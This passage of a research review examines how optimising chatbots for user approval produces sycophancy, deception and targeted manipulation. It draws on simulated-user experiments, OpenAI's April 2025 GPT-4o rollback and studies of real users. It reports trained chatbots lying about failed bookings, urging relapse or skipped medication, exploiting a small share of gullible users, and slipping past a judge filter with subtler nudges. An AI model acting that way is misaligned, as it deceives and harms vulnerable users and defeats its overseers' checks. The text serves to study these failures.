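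3. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the chatbot's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.

The next round uses the updated chatbot. The training method, KTO, needs only individual replies labeled good or bad, not comparisons between answers to the same prompt. This suits companies that collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

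There were four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** A user with a problem such as gambling, anger or drug use is tempted to give in, and rates the chatbot highly if it supports this. The chatbot also sees notes on the user's history and character.
- **Booking help:** A user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see, and users tend to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentions it.
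- **Advice on actions:** A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. If the user goes ahead, the experience is pleasant, which can raise the next rating.
- **Political questions:** A user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that reveal their own.

Conversations in the therapy and political settings end after one reply, and those in the other two after two replies. The average ratings rose in all four:

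| Setting | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on actions | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 |

These numbers measure only approval. To measure harm, the researchers mostly used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. The original chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on actions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

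For example, a chef who had quit heroin after an overdose asked about taking a little before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. It told a couple it had reserved a table for their anniversary, although the reservation system was down. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. When a user hinted that violence might be necessary in politics, the chatbot agreed and praised Stalin's results.

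Some of this behaviour carried over to settings the chatbot had not trained in. After training only on advice, it also lied consistently about bookings, and its average rating for booking help rose from 2.9 to 7.7. Training on therapy talk raised its rating on political questions to 9.6, as high as training on political questions did.

### Feedback, beliefs, choices or preferences?

The four settings differ in what the chatbot had to change to get a better rating:

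| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | What this mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support a wish the user already had | Feedback |
| Political questions | Endorse an opinion the user already had | Feedback |
| Booking help | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded | A belief, and through it the feedback |
| Advice on actions | Encourage a user who was undecided | A choice, and possibly a preference |

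Most of the result is therefore feedback gaming, not a change in what people want. In therapy talk and political questions, the simulated user arrives with a wish or an opinion and rates one reply, and then the interaction ends. A real person might act on the encouragement or come to hold the opinion more strongly, but the chatbot would get no reward for that. In booking help, the couple want their table as much as before but are wrong about whether they have one.

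Advice on actions comes closest to changing what a user wants, because the chatbot can earn reward by influencing the user's decision. After the chatbot's first reply, another model estimates how likely the user is to take the action, and a random draw based on that estimate decides whether they do. Users who take the action come back pleased and tend to rate the second reply well. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and the share of users who took the action rose greatly. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender earned extra clicks in a similar way, by first changing its users' opinions.

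Even so, leaving out risks affects the patient's beliefs. If the transplant patient would go back to taking the drug after reading about organ rejection, the chatbot has misled the patient without changing any preference. The experiment did not check this, and a conversation of two replies is too short to show a lasting change.

Williams and colleagues chose "gaming" over "feedback tampering", a term other researchers had used, for a similar reason. They felt that "feedback tampering" fits deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as a change in preferences or values. They add that their chatbots could also be described mathematically as changing the user's reward function. In a DR-MDP, for instance, the cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, so a lie about a booking would count as such a change.

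The experiments also provide little evidence about the theorem that a long enough horizon favours influence. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

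### When only 2% of users reward harm

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, described in the notes as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded support for harmful wishes. The others, described as independent, rewarded sensible advice.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully towards them while treating everyone else properly. In one pair of test cases, a restaurant owner called Mateo wrote that his temper was driving away his staff and his wife. The two versions of his notes differed only in his character traits. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger, but it told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should yell at them more.

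The ratings show how training on a mixed population teaches a chatbot to discriminate:

| Chatbot | Average rating from gameable users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

A chatbot trained only with gameable users did very badly with everyone else, so a developer would soon notice. The one trained with 2% gameable users did better with both groups. With that mix of users, the average rating would rise from about 6.7 to 7.1, which would look like a modest improvement.

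A blog post with the same title, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of gameable conversations may matter more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If this is right, a product with hundreds of millions of users could supply enough examples even if gameable users were very rare.

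The word "gullible" in the notes might have made gameable users too easy to identify. In further experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed the clue. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later replies. It made more mistakes in this version, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

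A model usually can't target individual contractors in this way, so in standard RLHF it can learn only tricks that work on contractors in general.

### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples from two publicly available safety datasets into every round of training, hoping to prevent the chatbot's most harmful replies. This helped little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

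It did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests. One of these asks quiz questions with and without a hint of the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is…", and measures how far the hint shifts the model's accuracy. Another gives the model unfinished sentences and checks whether at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower numbers are better on both:

| Chatbot | Average shift in quiz accuracy (percentage points) | Chance of a toxic completion |
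|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14 | 12% |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 21 | 18% |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 13 | 10% |
| Therapy talk, all gameable, with safety data | 6 | 4% |
| Booking help | 14 | 12% |
| Advice on actions | 11 | 10% |
| Political questions | 23 | 15% |

The chatbot with added safety data scored best on both tests but still encouraged gameable users' harmful wishes. The chatbot that lied about bookings scored the same as the original. Scores got worse only after training on political questions or on therapy talk in which all users were gameable. On another sycophancy test, which checks whether a model praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it, none of the trained chatbots scored worse than the original.

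A quiz with hints measures whether a model gives in to a user's opinion about facts, so it is a poor test of whether a model makes false claims about bookings. Its prompts also don't mark any user as gameable. When a reader of the blog post asked about this, the researchers guessed that adding the gameable character traits to the prompts would make the scores much worse.

### Filtering with a judge

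The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, however well users had rated them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini a list of principles, one that removed everything with a harm score above 2 out of 5, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These often reduced harm, but none solved the problem or was clearly the best.

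According to the blog post, the filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge recognised most harmful replies, but the chatbot learned from the ones that remained. Suppose the judge removes every reply with a harm score above 2. If users rate replies that score 2 higher than replies that score 1, training pushes the chatbot towards more indulgent replies, which may eventually score above 2. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. A developer would therefore have to check that the remaining data do not consistently reward slightly more harmful replies, which is much harder than removing the harmful ones.

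The judge missed much of the harm in booking help and advice on actions. It had access to the booking errors, and its instructions classed hiding them from the user as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first.

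The nudge is closer to changing what someone wants than the lie was. The lie didn't change the user's wish for a ticket, and the user would discover it at the door. After the nudge, the user may stop wanting to go, and there is nothing to discover. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a conference talk about the work, Carroll compares such fixes to whack-a-mole, where the developer removes one form of manipulation and a subtler one appears because it is still rewarded.

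A judge may be more useful for checking replies before they reach users. The blog post reports that GPT-4o-mini, used this way, could block most harmful conversations in the therapy and political-question settings. It would still let through the subtler nudges in the other two settings.

Letting the model reason before it answers did not help much either. The researchers gave trained chatbots a private scratchpad and asked them to examine their motives. The chatbots sometimes wrote openly about exploiting a user, but usually they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot wrote that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. Training had not used the scratchpad, so it had not directly rewarded such reasoning. According to an earlier version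 of the paper, the scratchpad stopped the chatbot from inventing bookings when it helped users with them, but the chatbot still didn't mention the error.

After Carroll's talk, an audience member asked whether developers could train a model to recognise gameable users and exclude their ratings. Carroll thought the idea might work, since the chatbot's reasoning sometimes identified what made a user gameable, but the team did not test it. It could not work for booking help, where every user is gameable because none of them can see the error.

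### How realistic are the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their simulation are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't always fail, and skipping medication doesn't always feel wonderful. Their main defence is the 2% result: if a small minority of real users rate replies in the way they simulated, training may find and exploit them. They give four reasons to expect such users:

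- People may like replies that support their existing views.
- They may rate a reply before its bad effects appear.
- They may not see everything the chatbot does.
- Some may deliberately reward harmful replies to corrupt the training.

This is a good answer to the objection that most people are not like the simulated users, but a weaker one to the objection that real feedback is sparse and inconsistent. In the simulation, every conversation gets a rating, and gameable users reliably reward the same thing. Meta's users seldom gave hearts, and a person with a gambling problem may welcome encouragement one day and resent it the next. The signal from a 2% minority would therefore be much weaker than in the experiment. But a large company has far more conversations to learn from, and we can't tell from the simulation whether the weaker signal or the larger number of conversations would matter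 more.

The researchers say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, and that only experiments in real products could establish how common it is. They did not run any because repeated deployment would be expensive and, in settings like these, ethically doubtful. They found the same pattern when they trained models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. These are all small models by today's standards. A more capable model might be better at working out which users are gameable, but its safety training might also be harder to undo, and the experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

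### Human judges who approved wrong answers

Researchers already had evidence from real people of a milder form of feedback gaming. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), studied models that answered questions or wrote programs while human evaluators judged whether the results were correct. After RLHF, the models had learned to persuade evaluators that their results were correct even when the results were wrong.

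To test whether the reward was the cause, the researchers also trained models with a perfect reward. A question-answering model earned reward only if its answer was correct, and a programming model only if its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, this was partly because training had not improved the explanations, which were often unconvincing, and evaluators reported being unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses from the ordinary, imperfect reward.

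In this study, the models changed what evaluators believed about an answer but not what they wanted from it. Williams and colleagues argue that the study supports their own results and probably understates the problem with user feedback, because users are easier to game than outside evaluators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after Williams and colleagues first released their results, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The company had released the version on 24 and 25 April 2025 as an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that day it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions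 the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

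Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal but loses by 1.5 points on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If each has half the weight, the candid answer loses by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Training then favours flattery, even though the candid answer's lead on the main signal is unchanged. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

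Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release didn't include one for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was badly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI assesses such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers users prefer, and by how much they use the product. The update had trained the model to get more approval, so flattery was likely to look like an improvement in a trial that measured approval. The expert testers, who were not just reporting how much they liked the answers, came closer to noticing the problem.

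OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change should help if flattery eventually annoys people, as clickbait does, but not if they come to like it. OpenAI also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. In its second account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to expert testers.

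OpenAI used ratings from real users in training and, by its own early assessment, these ratings probably made a widely used model more sycophantic. The company changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, as in the 2% experiment, or whether anyone's preferences changed during the few days the update was live.

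### Approval in today's products

OpenAI's accounts describe its plans in the spring of 2025 and are not evidence of how it trains its models today. In them, OpenAI does not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it calls a useful signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings can therefore remain part of training, as long as other signals outweigh them where they reward flattery and someone tests whether those signals do.

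Makers of companion apps may have less reason to limit how far they optimise for users' approval. The Washington Post reports that smaller companies offering AI friends and partners have openly embraced optimising for engagement. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This does not show that the training caused the harm, and other companies may train the same way without saying so.

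Meta's experiment with hearts is still the closest thing to a controlled test with real users. It used a larger and more varied group of people than any simulation, but it measured average scores, and in the 2% experiment the harm did not show up in the averages. To look for the same pattern in a real product, a company would have to compare how its model answers similar requests from different kinds of user, before and after training on their ratings.

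## Do AI systems change what real people want?

Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users in their experiments, so they did not measure how a chatbot affects people. Other researchers have studied real users, and their work is relevant to three claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose a chatbot often praises long-distance running, and many of its users take up running.

- **The chatbot changed them.** To show this, researchers need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it.
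- **The change raised the chatbot's reward.** This requires evidence that people who have taken up running rate the chatbot more highly than they otherwise would.
- **Training selected for the change.** This requires evidence that the chatbot praises running because training rewarded it for turning people into runners.

A chatbot could change people by accident, without being rewarded for it. Most available studies test only whether AI changes people, and they usually measure beliefs, intentions or choices soon after a single conversation.

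### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advisers. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They chose only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Their measure was the action endorsement rate:

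replies that explicitly affirm the user's action / replies that explicitly affirm or reject it

According to the paper, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports this as 49 percent more likely. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the paper's wording in its text but describes the figure as percentage points under a chart. If people affirm an action 39% of the time, 49% more often would be 58%, while 49 percentage points more would be 88%.

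The paper's data show that the overall figure of 49 is in percentage points. Its chart for the advice requests labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%, and these differences average 48. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists the underlying rates, which are 39.1% for humans and between 77% and 94% for the models. The models' average is about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The overall figure appears to be the average of the results for the three sets of prompts, which were 48, 51 and 47. A percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there is zero.

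Most replies took no explicit side, and these rates leave them out. GPT-4o, for example, explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action in only 632 of 2,981 replies to requests for advice. It affirmed the action in 19% of all its replies, compared with 12% for humans. Across the 11 models, this share ranged from 11% to 40%. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the figures do not describe the newest models.

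### Feeling right and being willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from the Reddit forum, such as that of a man who tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done in the imagined situation. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with an affirming or a critical chatbot over eight rounds.

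Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Both scales ran from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the affirming replies than with the critical ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
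| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, willingness to repair was 28%, 21% and 10% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an affirming reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. The affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

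Every group in the experiments received a reply. In the live chat, people rated themselves at about 4.2 after talking to the critical chatbot and 5.2 after talking to the affirming one. If they would have given themselves 5.2 without a conversation, the affirming chatbot had no effect and the critical one lowered their rating by about a point. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral replies as a comparison, but found that people often took them as approval.

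The affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, while the critical one was instructed to treat those actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The live experiment is therefore good evidence that people feel more in the right after talking to a typical chatbot than after talking to a very critical one. It doesn't show whether they feel more in the right than they would have on their own.

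The ratings also measure beliefs and intentions, which can change while preferences stay the same. The chatbot may convince someone that she did nothing wrong, so that she sees no reason to apologise even though she wants to keep her friend as much as before. The researchers took the ratings straight after the conversation, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

### Advice compared with no advice

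*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that received no advice. The study's 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to another person. They first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

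The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving on average 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This could push people with opposite leanings further apart. For example, if people who lean towards generosity give $6 without advice and the others give $2, a chatbot that encouraged both leanings might move them to $7 and $1.

Conlon and Schwardmann instead found that talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the two groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a fairly small effect relative to how much people's choices varied. Counting results that were at least marginally significant, the groups moved closer in 10 of the 30 tasks and further apart in one. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them together less, but did not drive them further apart than having no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected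 AI advice to increase the gap.

The most likely explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot even though it favoured their side. In tasks with a correct answer, its advice made their choices 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. The gap also closed more when the chatbot mentioned more facts or a greater share of opposing arguments. A user who expects a chatbot to agree with her can allow for that and still consider the objections it raises. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which fits this explanation.

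These results do not contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who made a different comparison. The subject may also matter, since a chatbot can supply facts about investing but has only one person's account of a quarrel between friends. Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much convergence in tasks that depend on personal preferences as in those with a correct answer. But people who give more money after hearing a new argument may not have acquired a new preference.

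Political attitudes seem harder to shift by agreement alone. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarising issues, although models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes changed them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the first of these experiments, in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. It also reports that sycophantic chatbots gave people a higher opinion of themselves, which is again a change in belief.

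### Persuasion and repeated use

In other experiments, researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a particular position. These experiments show how much AI can change people's minds when told to, which is different from what a product does by default.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports an American experiment in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, more than campaign videos or digital flyers typically do. But the conversation itself may contribute little. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read or discussed the same opposing arguments in different forms. Their attitudes moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither personalised messages nor interactive chats moved them more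 than a single generic message.

The effect on factual beliefs can be larger. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, participants told a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the chatbot argued against it. Their belief fell by 10 points, or about 12%. The reduction was about the same whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, tested whether such changes last by contacting participants again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Participants had talked about legal kidney markets or free trade with a chatbot that used one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian, deontological (based on moral duties), emotional or narrative. All four shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. Only the narrative arguments had effects that lasted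 longer.

This comes closer than the other experiments to a lasting change in preferences, because someone's attitude to kidney markets is partly a preference between a world with them and a world without them. But the attitude may have changed because of a new belief, such as how many lives a market would save. Sheen also used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, so the effects of current systems may differ in size.

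Repeated use does not always have a measurable effect. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people had repeated friendly conversations with an AI and, for comparison, also spent a period writing a journal. Their attitude to AI chatbots averaged 3.37 after the conversations and 3.40 after the journal. The data were about six times as likely if the conversations had no effect as if they had one. However, the study was small and measured attitudes to AI, not what people wanted in the rest of their lives.

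### One and a half million conversations with Claude

Experiments last minutes or weeks and usually assign people a topic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse placed to live by their own values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

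- **Distorted beliefs:** The assistant leads the person to think that the forest is only degraded scrubland.
- **Distorted value judgements:** The person knows the facts, but comes under pressure to accept that economic needs should override the environment, which is not what they really think.
- **Distorted actions:** The person wants to protect the forest, but asks the assistant to write a public comment, and the comment does not reflect this view.

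In the report's terms, these are roughly changes in beliefs, preferences and behaviour. The match for preferences is inexact because Sharma and colleagues define values as deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, so a new taste in music would not count as a change in values.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured *potential* for distortion. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read and rate the conversations. The potential for distorted value judgements, for instance, is moderate if someone regularly asks the assistant to decide what is right and wrong, and severe if they systematically leave moral judgement to it. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

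About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but above one in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

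The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, including some in which users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed and then acted on them. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some of these users sent a message that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

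They found no case of an actual distortion of value judgements, the category closest to a change in preferences. This is only weak evidence that such changes are rare, because the method depends on users showing in the same conversation that something went wrong. Someone whose values had changed might have no regrets. Alice, for example, ended up satisfied after her assistant soothed her until she no longer wished to eat healthily.

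Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the topics where such conversations were most common, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole increase. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

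Observational data like these cannot show how much Claude changed anyone. A user who believes her family is spying on her may have held the belief for years, and might have found confirmation elsewhere. In most conversations with potentially distorted beliefs, users looked for validation and built on it when they received it. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over time.

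Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no clear long-term benefit to people's psychological or social well-being. Luettgau and colleagues did find that people readily follow an AI's personal advice. Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") reports on a South Korean government survey in which 449 of the 1,019 AI users had used AI for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner, though some of them might have made the same decision anyway.

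### Which chatbots do people want to use again?

If people prefer chatbots that influence them, their approval could reward the influence. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. They were also 13% more willing to use the affirming chatbot again in the two experiments that compared chatbots directly, without labelling any reply as human.

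Lee describes a similar experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in October 2026. Its 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the chatbot that challenged them felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one.

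Lee gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, but did not test whether those people made better decisions. Each participant had only one conversation. Over several months, some might come to value a chatbot that challenges them.

People do not always prefer a chatbot that agrees with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of novices solving technical problems, participants rated a less sycophantic chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and helping them improve. People may therefore like about as much agreement as chatbots already provide, and dislike both open criticism and obvious flattery. They may also want less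 agreement when solving a problem than when they are upset about a relationship.

Sharma and colleagues found that, in everyday use, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. Many of the latter users had expressed regret. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice and dislike an influence, but not when they are unaware of it.

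None of this shows that *changing* people raises a chatbot's reward. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people may have rated the affirming chatbot highly because agreement is pleasant, and the increase in their confidence may have been a side effect that did not raise the ratings. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people whose minds have changed rate later replies more highly than people whose minds have not. Sharma and colleagues could not do this with their data, and they also did not know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

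### Has training selected for it?

Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. They did not test this in their experiments, where they used instructions rather than further training to make the chatbots affirming or critical. The GPT-4o episode and the training on simulated users are more direct evidence that optimising for approval can increase sycophancy, but neither provides a measurement of change in a real person's preferences.

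Competition does not seem to be making models steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. A company can still release an unusually sycophantic model, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

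Sharma and colleagues directly tested whether a reward model favours replies that take over a user's judgement. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invite an assistant to do this, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among the replies. As the number of replies to select from grew, the share of selected replies that took over the user's judgement changed little. On these prompts, the reward model provided no strong incentive for such replies, but it did not discourage them either.

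That result depends on what counts as taking over someone's judgement. When a user asked whether something was morally right, the researchers counted a direct answer but not a reply that referred the user back to their own values. But a person can ask for a direct opinion and still be free to disagree with it. The researchers also found that the model grading the replies was sometimes inconsistent, and they caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

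A developer could test all three claims by training two versions of a model, one with users' ratings and one without, and randomly assigning people to use one for several months. It would also have to measure what people want before and after, and check whether the people whose wants changed gave higher ratings. Meta's experiment with hearts had part of this design, but it did not measure users' preferences.

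## What could a system optimise when preferences change?

Real-time, final, initial and myopic reward can all favour influence that people would object to. Carroll and colleagues compare these four objectives with four others, two of which they propose.

### Preferences people would have had anyway

Initial reward can hold people to preferences they would have outgrown. Natural-shifts reward avoids this by evaluating each step with the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing. The system maximises the expected value of

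U_NS = sum over all steps t and cognitive states θ of P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The classical listener comes to prefer jazz after five days of hearing it. Under real-time reward, her assistant earned 250 points over 30 days by playing jazz and 180 by playing classical. If she would have kept preferring classical without the assistant, natural-shifts reward evaluates all 30 days by that preference, so playing jazz earns nothing and playing classical still earns 180.

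The formula uses only her probable preferences, not her actual ones. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she would have come to prefer jazz on her own by June. In June, jazz scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 and classical scores 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so the assistant plays jazz even if she still prefers classical.

Natural-shifts reward also leaves out any dissatisfaction that the system has caused. Without his assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition, so the objective evaluates every step by that ambition. The assistant therefore keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate poetry. For the same reason, the objective still favours clickbait after clickbait has destroyed the reader's trust.

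To use this objective, developers have to estimate how people's preferences would develop without the system. This gets harder once a product is popular, because comparable non-users become hard to find.

### A ban on influence

Carroll and colleagues also propose constrained real-time reward, which evaluates each step by the person's preferences at that moment but forbids any influence on them:

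maximise U_RT, subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

Under this rule, the music assistant can't turn a classical listener into a jazz listener, however many points it would gain, and Derek's assistant can't push him into poetry.

The two sets of probabilities must match exactly, so an app would break the rule if it made even 1% more of its users lose interest in football. An assistant would also break it by telling Alice how many calories a burger has, if this changed how she evaluated ordering one, because cognitive states include beliefs. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy left.

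The rule also prevents a system from stopping harmful changes. If a user were likely to develop a gambling problem anyway, the system would have to leave that likelihood unchanged.

This objective requires even more knowledge than natural-shifts reward. Developers must know how preferences would develop without the system, and must also predict how each policy they consider would affect people, accurately enough to show that the effect is zero.

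### One version of the person

If designers are convinced that one version of a person has the right preferences, they can use that version's reward function throughout. This is called privileged reward:

U_PR = R_θ\*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ\*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ\*(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

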